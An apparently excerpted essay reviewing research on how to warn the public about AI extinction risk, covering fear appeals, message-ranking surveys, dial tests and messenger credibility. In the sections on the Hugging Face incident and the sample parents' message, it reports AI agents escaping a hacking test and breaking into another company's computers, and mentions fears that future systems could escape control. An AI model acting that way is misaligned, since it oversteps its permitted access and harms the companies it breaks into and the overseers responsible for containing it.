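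Afterwards, everyone rated their belief in climate change and their support for policies such as carbon taxes, and said whether they would share a fact about food and carbon emissions on social media. They could also do up to eight pages of a tedious number-checking task, and the researchers paid for a real tree for each page. This let the researchers test whether a message that changes opinions also leads people to act.

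Johanna Röniger ran a similar but much smaller experiment with messages about AI for her master's dissertation at Oxford. She divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read a different article. All three articles explained that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful one emphasised promising work to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

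Röniger asks readers to treat her results with caution because she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. One reader of her summary also pointed out that she used only one article for each tone. If the fearful article was clearer or duller than the hopeful one, that could have caused some of the difference.

The remaining AI experiment, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's views. To check that reading could change views at all, the researchers gave one group a "Doomsday" packet of three excerpts about catastrophic risks and severe harms from AI. The analysis covers 97 of these readers.

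### Belief in the danger

Fear probably makes people rate a danger as greater. In Röniger's experiment, the fearful article raised perceived existential risk the most, then the mixed one, then the hopeful one. On a seven-point scale, 9% of those who read the fearful article called the risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. The share who called it "extremely low" was a third of the control group's. This matters for reaching sceptics, because the people who rate the risk lowest are the ones a speaker most wants to persuade.

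Readers also found the frightening article less credible than the others, which partly offset the effect of the fear. A speaker could lose the whole benefit with an audience that starts out more suspicious than a paid survey panel.

The "Doomsday" readers came to see AI's effect on society as less positive. Hou and colleagues found that their data were about 147,000 times more likely if these views had changed than if they had not. This ratio, called a Bayes factor, measures the strength of the evidence. Readers also became less confident that testing can make AI safe, with a Bayes factor of about 37.

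The evidence was inconclusive on whether participants became more worried about losing control of AI, which is closer to what Coxon and Hubinger fear. All these figures are before-and-after comparisons without a control group. The questions about safety testing and loss of control also differed between the two surveys, which may itself have shifted the answers in either direction. The question about society was the same both times and gives better evidence, though people who have just read several pages about catastrophe may guess what the researchers expect.

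The best-known evidence on the other side is *Apocalypse Soon?*, a 2011 article by the psychologists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer. They started from the observation that many people need to believe that the world is just and that people who behave well will be all right. A message in which innocent children suffer for other people's emissions contradicts that belief, and people can protect it by rejecting the message.

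Feinberg and Willer ran two small experiments. In one, students read a news story about global warming that ended either with devastating consequences or with possible solutions. The dire ending made students more sceptical that warming was happening, particularly those who believed strongly in a just world. In the other, people unscrambled sentences suggesting either that the world is just or that it is unjust, then watched frightening videos about warming. Those given the "just world" sentences were more sceptical afterwards and less willing to change their own behaviour.

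Readers of the story with solutions also learned that the problem could be solved, so the story's advantage could come from efficacy, as Witte would suggest, rather than from sparing their belief in a just world. The experiment with sentences is better evidence for the theory because everyone in it saw the same kind of frightening message.

The 63-country test, which Willer later co-authored with many others, gives little sign of a general backlash. None of the 11 treatments lowered average belief in climate change. The most effective one, which made the problem feel closer in time and place, raised belief by 2.3%. But Vlasceanu and colleagues sorted people by their belief in climate change, not by their belief in a just world, so they could have missed a backlash confined to people who believe the world is just.

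### Support for policies

The effect on policy support depends on the policy and the audience. Röniger asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles raised support above the control group's level. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles were not statistically significant, so the result does not show that hope persuades better than fear.

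In her analysis, people who felt more afraid were more likely to support regulation, whichever article they had read. The hopeful article aroused less fear, but it seems to have made up for this by being more credible and by persuading readers that regulation would work. This fits Bigsby and Albarracín's finding about response efficacy and suggests that a speaker could frighten listeners about the danger while giving them hope that the law would help.

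That combination may not suit every proposal. Röniger also asked about a six-month pause in some AI development, and the fearful article raised support for it the most. Feeling hopeful lowered support for a pause, presumably because people see less need to stop if they think others are dealing with the problem. Campaigners for a new regulator can therefore talk about progress in safety research, but doing so may undermine the case for a pause.

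The "Doomsday" result raises a similar problem. Readers who lose confidence in safety testing might conclude that companies should stop building the systems or that nothing will help. Hou and colleagues did not ask readers which policies they supported.

The gloomy message reduced support for climate policies among people whose belief in climate change was low or moderate (from 0 to about 65 on a 100-point scale). A speaker who frightens a sympathetic audience and then repeats the speech to doubters could therefore lose support among the people who most need persuading. However, Vlasceanu and colleagues had to estimate the treatment groups' prior beliefs, and the sample had relatively few strong sceptics, since average belief was already about 86 out of 100.

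Writing to a future child raised average policy support by 2.6%, more than any other treatment, and helped at nearly every level of belief in climate change. Information about effective collective action also increased policy support, but mainly among people who already had at least a modest belief in climate change. It made even strong sceptics somewhat more likely to believe in the problem. This is some evidence that messages about what a group can achieve help when no individual can avert the danger.

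### Sharing and talking

In the 63-country test, the gloomy message raised willingness to share climate information by 12.1% (94% credible range 9.8 to 14.6), the largest effect of any treatment. The effect extended to people who generally did not believe in climate change.

People offered to share the information that eating less meat and dairy cuts emissions, not the gloomy message itself, so the treatment did more than make a dramatic story spread. Still, the result is consistent with Ball's complaint that apocalyptic claims attract the most clicks. A campaigner who judges a warning by how far it spreads could easily choose the one that lowers sceptics' support for policy.

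Strong emotion, whether fear or hope, seems to encourage conversation about AI. Röniger's fearful and hopeful articles both made people more likely to say they would look for more information or start a discussion in the next six months, but the effects were fairly small. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, also found that frightening messages about vaccination generally increased word of mouth and the search for information. These findings don't show what people say when they talk, and someone could start a conversation about AI extinction to make fun of it.

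### Costly action

There is much less evidence that fear gets people to do anything difficult. No treatment in the 63-country test increased the number of trees people planted, and the gloomy message appeared to reduce it. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that vivid descriptions of climate change may make planting a tree seem futile. This would be an example of Witte's problem, in which people accept the threat but see no point in the remedy.

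Another possible explanation is that participants ran out of patience before they reached the planting task, since the treatments that reduced planting were the ones that took longest to complete. The letter to a future child also reduced planting, though it was not designed to frighten anyone. When the researchers adjusted for the time each treatment took, some of the losses remained and five other treatments showed gains. It is therefore unclear how much of the gloomy message's effect came from its tone.

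The health studies don't settle whether frightening messages change behaviour. The vaccination review found only one study that measured behaviour, in which a frightening flipchart made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccination. Bigsby and Albarracín cite an earlier meta-analysis by Peters and colleagues in which the average effect on behaviour across eight comparisons was 0.11, too small to distinguish from zero. In Tannenbaum and colleagues' larger collection, messages that stressed both how severe a danger was and how likely it was to affect the listener did change behaviour. Messages that stressed severity alone may have had no effect, since the interval ran from −0.08 to 0.42.

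Extinction warnings rely heavily on severity, and neither AI experiment measured whether people gave up time or money after reading one. Making the task more personal does not reliably help. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* reports that telling people their own carbon footprint, a popular method among environmental organisations, failed to change their behaviour. The safest request is probably a single action with a clear route to a result, such as contacting a legislator before a vote on a particular bill, because people can see the purpose of their effort and don't have to keep it up.

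## Should a speaker start with extinction or with nearer harms?

A campaigner who wants people to contact a legislator about AI has to decide which danger to mention first. Researchers call this choice framing. Many campaigners advise starting with harms people already see, such as lost jobs or chatbots that hurt teenagers, and getting to extinction later, if at all. Others think this approach wastes time or misleads the audience.

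### The Seismic Foundation's ranking

Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to get the public involved in AI policy. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative.

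When people rate messages one at a time, many give nearly everything a high score. The team therefore used best-and-worst choice scaling, also known as MaxDiff. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, picked at random, and the person chose the most and least compelling. Each message appeared about 3,500 times in total.

Suppose a woman sees four messages, one each about jobs, children, weapons and extinction, and picks jobs as best and extinction as worst. Those two choices show that she ranks jobs above the other three, and children and weapons above extinction. This settles five of the six possible pairs, and only the order of children and weapons remains unknown.

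| Message | Chosen as best | Chosen as worst | Score: (best − worst) / times shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 5 | 1 | +0.4 |
| Children | 3 | 1 | +0.2 |
| Weapons | 1 | 3 | −0.2 |
| Extinction | 1 | 5 | −0.4 |

In the real survey, jobs ranked first and children second. The three messages about children also had the most consistent scores, so their exact wording seemed to matter less. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. People tended to pick inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling, and existential risk had the lowest average. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

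### What a ranking leaves out

The scores in the example add up to zero because every "best" comes with a "worst". A low score therefore means only that a message did worse than the others in the set. If the campaigner replaced the jobs message with a dull one about software licences, extinction would probably score higher, even though nobody had become more worried about it.

A ranking also doesn't show how much the messages differ in their effect on what people do. For example, the jobs message might get 30% of people in one town to sign a petition and the extinction message 29%, while in another town the figures might be 30% and 2%. If people in both towns prefer the jobs message equally often, the messages get the same scores in both places, but a campaigner has much reason to drop the extinction message only in the second town.

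The Seismic survey measured only what people said they would do; nobody in it signed or wrote anything. The averages can also miss a small group of very committed people. In the table, one person in ten chose extinction as the best message, and a campaign might gain more from that person's volunteer work at weekends than from five people who mildly prefer to hear about jobs.

Three messages are a small sample of a theme. One of the mental health messages, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," did so badly that it lowered the average for the whole theme. The other two averaged about zero. Better messages about extinction might also have scored higher, but they would have had a large gap to close.

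### Why did extinction come last?

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons. People avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The team admits that it inferred all three from research on other subjects and has no direct evidence that they apply to AI.

The first reason is the weakest. It relies on terror management theory, and large replications failed to reproduce that theory's central finding. It also doesn't fit the survey's results well, because weapons of mass destruction kill people too, yet messages about them did better than messages about extinction. Respondents may have found the threat from weapons easier to believe than extinction.

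The results give the third reason mixed support. Older people with grown-up children responded strongly to messages about jobs and children, but people without children, who can't have been thinking of their own, ranked the children theme second. Clearer Thinking also surveyed 403 people in October 2025 and found that they were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on themselves.

A simpler explanation is that many people doubt that AI will cause extinction or think other problems matter more. These were the two most common objections that Rethink Priorities recorded. People who hold these views would rank an extinction message low even if they weren't defending themselves against thoughts of death.

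Later evidence does support one observation by Trippenbach and colleagues, that a catastrophe is easier to take seriously when something like it has already happened on a smaller scale. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, affected public opinion although no full nuclear war had ever happened. They say this was because viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War.

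### Tests that come closer to action

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, set out to measure what people do. Its funding proposal on Manifund, a site where donors back research projects, described telling separate groups of people about different harms from AI, then recording both their intentions and actions such as signing a petition. This avoids the main weakness of a ranking because nobody has to choose between messages.

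The group ran the experiment on 3,467 British adults and released the results in March 2026. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that total doesn't show which harm prompted them to sign. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

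Messages about extinction did badly in both countries, and because the two tests used quite different methods, the finding is much harder to dismiss. The tests agree less about what should replace extinction. Seismic included no environmental messages, so jobs may have come first there only because a stronger message was missing. In an online experiment by the economist Abel Brodeur, a negative message about AI's effect on the environment increased support for regulation and reduced support for subsidies, which is some further evidence for the environmental theme.

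Worry about jobs may also fail to make people want political action. In Seismic's focus groups, people cared a great deal about their work but usually thought it was up to them to retrain. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave people forecasts that transformative AI would arrive at dates ranging from 2026 to 2060. Earlier dates made people slightly more worried but did not significantly change their views on government safety nets. The experiment tested the effect of the date, though, so a vivid message about redundancy might still have changed those views.

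Outside surveys, nearer harms have brought out more people. According to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026), opponents blocked or delayed 48 data-centre projects worth more than $150 billion in 2025. PauseAI's largest protest so far, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people. But residents who fight a data centre want to protect their own water, electricity bills and quiet, and they have a good chance of winning because a local council can give them what they want. The comparison therefore reflects their chance of winning as much as the framing of the harm.

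A better experiment is feasible. Researchers could give one group a message about extinction and another a message about jobs, then use the measures from *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026). In that study, participants put their names and email addresses to a real petition, could give away part of their payment, and could do a boring clicking task that earned an organisation 3 pence a click. The study compared persuasive strategies, such as stirring up moral outrage, rather than different dangers from AI.

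### A real incident

The research firm Engagious tested whole speeches. It held two rounds of dial tests, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen, and a discussion follows.

In the first round, the speech argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Axios reports that Altman himself dismissed Amodei's warnings as "fear-based marketing" after Amodei predicted an employment crisis just as his company was unveiling a powerful model.

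Between the rounds, more details came out about the July break-in at Hugging Face. Engagious cut the three executives from the speech and told that story instead. Most participants had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. Engagious says the change had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that warnings of catastrophe no longer struck people as implausible fearmongering.

This fits the explanation for *The Day After*, but the evidence is weak. Engagious published neither the size of the groups nor any dial scores, so it is unclear what "sizable" means. It also changed several things between the two speeches. It added the incident, removed the executives, acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with a claim that it is dehumanising. Conservatives may have warmed to the second speech mainly because it no longer relied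 on their trust in technology bosses.

Four randomly assigned groups could separate the effects of the two main changes. One group would hear about the executives, one about the Hugging Face incident, one about both and one about neither. If the incident caused the worry, both groups that heard about it should be more worried than the other two, whether or not they also heard about the executives.

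The incident is also a flawed example because Melanie Mitchell blamed it on poor security. If a speaker leaves that out, a listener who finds out later may discount everything else the speaker said. The break-in is good evidence that present systems can do serious and unexpected damage when people make mistakes, but much weaker evidence that a later system will kill everyone.

The most useful result from Engagious may be about remedies. In the first round, people supported six specific policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe:

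- the Department of Energy tests AI systems for risks
- companies report worrying incidents
- companies keep a "kill switch" for use in a crisis
- the United States tightens its export controls on AI chips
- states can pass their own AI safety laws if Congress does nothing
- citizens get more say over data centres

Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and liked these particular rules better than the general idea of "more regulation", roughly as solution aversion would predict. Some conservative men worried that China would ignore any limits the United States set for itself, and most of those men favoured a binding international agreement. Liberals were more worried that companies would flout the rules or that the government would enforce them badly.

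### A message in four steps

Engagious recommends starting with present problems, then describing the Hugging Face incident, then the future danger, and finally the rules that would help. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) gives similar advice for the beginning and the end, recommending concrete, real-life examples of harm and a link to a change in policy. It also recommends explaining clearly who designs and operates AI, so that the public can see how to influence it.

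An invented message for a parents' meeting might go like this:

> Some teenagers tell chatbots things that they won't tell their parents, and a few have come to serious harm. That worries me, but I'm also worried about something bigger. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, with the usual safeguards turned off. The agents got out of the test and broke into another company's computers. I know it sounds like a film. Nobody died, and the company could have been more careful. But AI companies are building much more capable agents, and some of their own researchers think that a future system could escape our control and kill everyone. I'd like a law that makes companies let outside experts test their strongest systems before release, both for harm to children and for whether they can break out. Companies should also have to report incidents like the one in July.

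The second sentence warns listeners that a bigger subject is coming, so that the change does not feel like a trick. The message begins with children, although jobs scored higher, because the same testing law could cover both chatbots that harm teenagers and AI agents that escape. Few laws would both help people who lose their jobs and reduce the risk of extinction.

Nobody has tested this message, and nobody seems to have tested the order of its parts. Seismic compared single messages. Engagious planned from the beginning to start with present concerns and does not mention any group that heard about extinction first. An obvious test would be to give two groups the same four parts, with one group hearing them in the order above and the other hearing the future danger first.

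### The case for starting with extinction

One campaigner who spent about a year at PauseAI used to believe in starting with nearer harms. He expected people who joined for any reason to become concerned about extinction eventually, as people who give up meat for the environment often come to care about animals. He then got the organisers of Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group with 80,000 members, to share PauseAI's material, but nobody joined as a result. A few media campaigns about copyright also got little attention.

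He still does not know why. Perhaps the artists wanted payment for their work, which a halt to the development of advanced AI would not have given them. If so, PauseAI failed because its request did not address their complaint, and it might have done better by asking them to support a law on training data, though that would have been a different campaign. He now thinks PauseAI should put extinction at the front of everything it does, including protests about more immediate harms. When the group accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments, for example, its signs and speeches gave extinction as a main reason to care.

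This is one person's experience, and it concerns recruiting volunteers, who have to do far more than sign a petition. But it is evidence against the assumption that anger about one harm from AI will automatically spread to another. The vegetarian comparison may also make the strategy look more promising than it is, because someone who has stopped eating meat has already done most of what an animal campaigner wants, while an artist who objects to image generators has not yet done anything about superintelligence.

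Warnings of extinction can also get people's attention. Jacob Coxon's thread led with extinction and reached an enormous audience ten months after the Seismic survey. Fortune (2026) counts at least five notable resignations or mass statements over safety at leading AI companies since 2023, and asks why this one took off. One difference is Evan Hubinger's public support. The Hugging Face incident was also fresh in people's minds, so the thread's reach doesn't show that a warning of extinction would do as well without a recent scare. It also doesn't show whether anyone acted on the warning.

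Some audiences find the argument persuasive even when a speaker starts with the worst case. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people before and after a Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, Kestin then put objections to him for about 35, and the audience asked questions. The 89 people who completed both surveys estimated the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded, and their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Nine of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate, and none lowered it. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimate, and the other eight didn't change theirs.

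These people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and their average estimate was above 50% before anyone spoke. Soares also co-wrote the study of his own talk. Another 40 people filled in only the first survey, and the most irritated members of the audience may well have been among them. The result suggests that newcomers who are already curious will listen to an argument about extinction, but it is little evidence of how someone like Philip Ball would respond.

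### Will listeners feel deceived?

The AI researcher Andrew Ng objects to message testing itself. In his letter *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, although he deeply disagrees with them. He is troubled by organisations that survey the public to find out what will turn people against AI. He was reacting to a British study, apparently Social Change Lab's, and now asks whether critics hold a consistent position or are "just promoting whatever concerns they think will sway the public". According to the listings site Reletter, the newsletter AI Panic also presented the study as a sign that "doomers" were changing their message.

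Campaigners have given Ng some grounds for suspicion. Trippenbach and colleagues openly recommend engaging people on nearer harms and then using that engagement to push for rules that also cover existential risk. A listener who joins a campaign about children and later learns that its organisers care mostly about superintelligence may feel used, even if everything they told her was true.

But people can worry about both, and a speaker who worries about teenagers isn't deceiving anybody by mentioning them first. He does deceive his audience if he raises a harm he doesn't care about, exaggerates one because it tested well, or hides the concern that made him speak. Ng gives the environment as an example, since he thinks the public already greatly overestimates the damage that data centres do. A campaigner who agrees with him should not raise the subject, even though it came top in Britain.

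Honesty is also practical, because anyone can read the published research on messages and a campaign can't count on keeping its strategy secret. No study appears to have measured how listeners react when a speaker moves from jobs or children to extinction, with or without announcing the shift first. A question about trust would be easy to add to the experiment on the order of the steps.

### Winning the wrong laws

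An honest campaign about nearer harms could succeed and still leave the larger danger untouched. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that lawmakers might respond to a teenager's suicide with age limits or parental controls and then consider the matter closed. They hope for broader measures, such as safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. They compare this to environmental policy, in which separate worries about air, wildlife and energy eventually combined, but they don't claim the same will happen with AI.

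So far there is not much sign that campaigns against nearer harms grow into a larger movement. In Waging Nonviolence (2025), Social Change Lab points to campaigners who persuaded cities such as San Francisco to ban facial recognition. These victories stayed local, dealt with a specific harm, and did not lead to one.

How much a law helps with catastrophe depends on the harm that prompted it. The rules below are examples, and experts could dispute the judgements in the last column.

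| Present problem | A rule that deals only with it | A rule that might also reduce catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots that harm teenagers | Age limits and parental controls | Outside tests before release, if they also cover hacking and escape |
| Agents that break into other companies | Stronger security at the companies under attack | Compulsory incident reports and a tested way to shut systems down |
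| Data centres that strain local water and power | A local vote on each project | A limit on total computing power, though companies could build abroad |
| Job losses | Retraining and unemployment pay | No obvious one, apart from slowing AI down |

Jobs ranked first in the American survey, but policies to help workers overlap least with policies to prevent extinction. A campaign that chose its subject by popularity alone could win better unemployment insurance without securing any safety tests.

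For some laws, the choice of opening may hardly matter. If Engagious is right that people support testing and incident reports whether or not they fear catastrophe, a speaker who wants only those rules doesn't need to convince anyone about extinction. Leaving out extinction is less likely to work for a pause or a treaty that would cost a great deal, because it is hard to justify stopping the most advanced AI research to protect teenagers from chatbots. In Johanna Röniger's experiment, the fearful article also raised support for a six-month pause the most. A speaker who wants a pause has to talk about the danger that would justify it, and supporters who joined over a nearer harm may leave once a narrower law has dealt with that harm.

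## Who should give the warning, and how certain should they sound?

Nate Soares thinks many people who warn about AI fail because they sound ashamed of what they believe. In 2025, shortly before he and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he urged these people to name the danger that really worries them rather than a milder one. He argued that listeners notice embarrassment and then treat the claim as embarrassing too.

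### Soares's case for plain speaking

Soares cares more about content than tone. A speaker can politely tell a senator he is free to disagree and still say AI may kill everyone. Soares approves of sentences such as "I'm not talking about a tiny risk", or of saying flatly that nobody should be racing to build superintelligence. He dislikes openings such as "Even if you think the chance of it happening is very small", and the safe remark that everyone would hate to see terrorists use AI to make bioweapons.

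One reader noticed that the sentences he likes mostly begin with "I", while the ones he dislikes tell listeners what they think or what "we can all agree" on. If the research on reactance applies here, that difference could matter more than how bold the claim is. "I think this will probably kill us" is a stark claim, but it leaves listeners free to disagree.

Soares's best story is about a dinner with an elected official. He encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest thing any of them said was that future AIs might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied with a bigger worry, that AI would start improving itself and wipe out humanity, perhaps beginning within three years. The guests had clearly misjudged the official. But the official was already worried, so the story doesn't show that plain speaking persuades people who aren't.

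Soares also points to the praise his book received before publication. Of the seven national security professionals he and Yudkowsky approached, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. That is an impressive response to a book with such a blunt title. But most of the elected officials and AI workers they asked declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book in private would not do so in public. Sending a more hedged version to a similar group would have been a fairer test, but nobody did this.

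The evidence from legislation is less clear. SB 1047 was a Californian bill that would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares advised its drafters to talk openly about extinction and demand tougher rules. They did not, the legislature weakened the bill further, and the governor vetoed it. One drafter concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial, while Soares concluded that it had been too timid. He argued that people who truly expected everyone to die would be unlikely to ask for annual reports, and that politicians can tell when something doesn't add up. He admits that the veto fits both views. He recalls thinking at the time that his version would be less likely to pass but would improve the public debate, though he acknowledges that this may be hindsight.

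Several readers objected to parts of Soares's advice. One said that speakers shouldn't treat a belief as obvious when it isn't obvious to their audience, and Soares agreed. Another puts the risk nearer 25% than 90% and fears that a badly designed halt could make things worse, so he can't honestly say "this should stop" without explaining what kind of stop he means. He compared such a slogan to Iranian leftists' confident calls to end the Shah's regime, which fell but not in the way they had wanted.

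Soares replies that people who argue over 25% and 90% forget how much they agree on. When an official asks how bad things look, they talk about their uncertainty over the number and never mention that they all consider the race reckless. This reply seems right for people who do all think so, but it can't help a speaker who is unsure whether the race is reckless.

His advice on authority is weaker. He suggests asking dismissive listeners what they know that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies don't. That question pressures the listener and invites the reply that other experts disagree. The conservatives in Engagious' first dial tests were also unmoved when a speech relied on the word of company heads.

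### Too cheerful or too dry

Evan Hubinger's post about Coxon met Soares's standard, since it said outright that AI could kill all humans, but it did not convince the programmer and blogger Alex Wennerberg that Hubinger felt what he was saying. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) complains that Hubinger announced possible extinction like a "fun little factoid", as if he were mentioning that many of his colleagues play *Magic: The Gathering*.

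Wennerberg has the opposite complaint about Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher. In November 2026 Shlegeris estimated a chance of perhaps 20% that within a year misaligned AI would stop people from living normally, because they were dead, enslaved or caught up in the resulting chaos. That is an astonishing claim, but Wennerberg thinks Shlegeris buried it in paragraphs of "dry qualifiers".

Wennerberg wants to know why the researchers have so much trouble convincing other people that they believe their own predictions. He accepts that they do, and he doesn't try to judge whether the predictions are true. He says that if he expected extinction next year with a probability of 10% or more, he would be out of his mind and wouldn't be making charts. He finds the protest group Stop AI easier to believe. Police have arrested its members for chaining themselves to the gates of OpenAI, and nobody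 accuses them of faking their beliefs.

Calm is poor evidence of insincerity. Surgeons and air traffic controllers speak calmly when lives are at stake, and people who have worried about something for ten years rarely still sound shocked. Wennerberg anticipates this, since he thinks the researchers have trained themselves to keep a cool head. He also suspects that some of them secretly enjoy the drama of an apocalypse, but the only evidence he offers is their prose. Still, a stranger reading one post doesn't know how long the writer has been worried, so an exclamation mark after "kill all humans" looks odd.

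The two complaints need different remedies. Shlegeris could have put his 20% in the first sentence and cut most of the rest. Hubinger was already brief. A more sombre sentence might have helped, but Wennerberg was also bothered by where Hubinger works.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Campaigners often remove the qualifiers that researchers add for accuracy, because they fear that doubt will weaken the message. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested whether it does in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531 (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020).

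In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. The control group saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read only that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone then rated how much they trusted the number and the report's writers.

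The table gives the average effects across the four online experiments, in standard deviations, compared with giving no uncertainty at all.

| How the text expressed uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| As a range around the figure | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| As a vague statement in words | −0.55 | −0.21 |

People who saw a range reasonably trusted the number slightly less, but they trusted the source about as much as before. A vague statement of uncertainty reduced trust more, perhaps because readers learned that something was wrong with the figure but not how wrong it was. A single word such as "estimated" didn't reduce trust, but readers didn't notice any uncertainty.

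Readers seemed to tolerate even a wide range. In the third experiment, they learned that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000, and their trust in the figure did not drop significantly. It did drop when the article gave the same range as "±99,000". The fourth experiment used figures on immigration, an issue that divides Britons, and people hostile to it reacted to the uncertainty much as others did. Readers of a real article on the BBC site noticed a range around the unemployment rate but trusted the rate and the statisticians no less.

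AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* concludes from this that it is fine to give the public uncertainty in numbers, which goes a little further than the evidence. All these figures described the past or present, which people can at least in principle count or measure. Van der Bles and colleagues note that people generally dislike uncertainty when they make decisions about the future. Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgement about an event that has never happened, and a range around it would mostly show how far experts disagree.

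The experiments still give some support to admitting doubt briefly and in numbers. A speaker could say, "My own guess is about 10%. Other researchers say anything from 1% to 50%, and none of us can calculate it." This doesn't obscure the danger, and it fits Soares's advice because the speaker is plain about what might happen and uncertain only about how likely it is. It is an open question whether a sceptic would trust this speaker more than one who simply said "10%".

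### Warning about AI while building it

According to Grist, an audience member at a talk on energy use once asked the speaker, the psychologist Shahzeen Attari, whether she had flown there. She later studied how much such questions matter. In *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*, Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019) asked 3,646 Americans to imagine a talk by a leading climate researcher with more than 150 publications. He recommended using less energy and argued for one of six policies, such as a carbon tax. Someone then asked about his home. Half the participants were told it was modest and efficient, and the rest were told it was large and wasteful.

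On a credibility scale from −1 to +1, the thrifty researcher averaged 0.51 and the wasteful one 0.07. This gap somewhat overstates the damage to the wasteful researcher's credibility, because one of the six questions in the score asked whether the researcher's behaviour matched his advice, and people who said no were only reporting what they had read. A more telling result is that support for most of the policies was about 0.2 points lower on a five-point scale when the wasteful researcher proposed them, although his house had no bearing on whether a carbon tax works. For renewable energy, which nearly everyone liked, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

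In a second experiment, with 1,772 people, researchers who used to fly constantly or waste energy at home, but had since changed their ways, were about as credible as those with small carbon footprints. Even partial reform was enough to restore their credibility. Participants apparently judged researchers by their current behaviour.

Nobody seems to have repeated these experiments with people who warn about AI, but Hubinger and Coxon allow a similar comparison. Hubinger says AI may kill everyone and works for a company that builds it. Coxon did the same until he resigned in September 2026, which makes him more like the reformed researcher. If the results carry over, his warning should be more credible than it would have been a month earlier, and his three years in the industry should do little harm to his credibility.

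The charge against Hubinger could be worse than the one against a climate scientist, because the scientist's flights add almost nothing to global warming, while an AI company's staff help to create what they fear. But Hubinger works on making AI safe, and some listeners will see that as consistent with his warning. Attari and colleagues chose home energy for their main experiment partly because many people excuse a researcher's flights as part of the job. Some people may likewise excuse a safety researcher for working at an AI company.

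Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and has criticised its safety practices, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people in AI safety risk being "too cozy" with AI companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt those companies much (*Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*). One of Soares's readers thought that having so many worried people work at AI companies weakens the message more than any amount of hedging.

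Insiders who stay at a company building the technology they warn about can at least raise the contradiction before somebody else does. Soares suggests they say that nobody should be allowed to race towards superintelligence, that they are building it only because they expect to be more careful than the next company, and that ideally every company would shut down. This is honest if they believe it, but it could remind listeners of the contradiction without excusing it. A researcher could test this by attributing the same warning to a current employee, a current employee who admits the contradiction, a former employee and a university professor.

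### Are committed activists better messengers?

Wennerberg finds Stop AI's members believable because they have sacrificed so much. But people can believe an activist is sincere and still want nothing to do with them. Nadia Bashir and colleagues found that people tend to think of feminists and environmentalists as militant and eccentric, and tested how this stereotype affects people's response to the message. The University of Toronto's *Haters* (2013) describes the main experiments.

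In one study, 62 students read about a feminist who fitted the stereotype, a feminist who did not, or a person whose views on feminism went unmentioned, then said how much they would like to associate with her. In another, 89 students read an article in favour of women's rights, attributed to one of three similar characters, and rated 22 statements about what they planned to do for the cause. They were less motivated when the article was attributed to the stereotypical feminist. The team repeated the work on environmentalism with 140 Americans online and drew the same conclusion.

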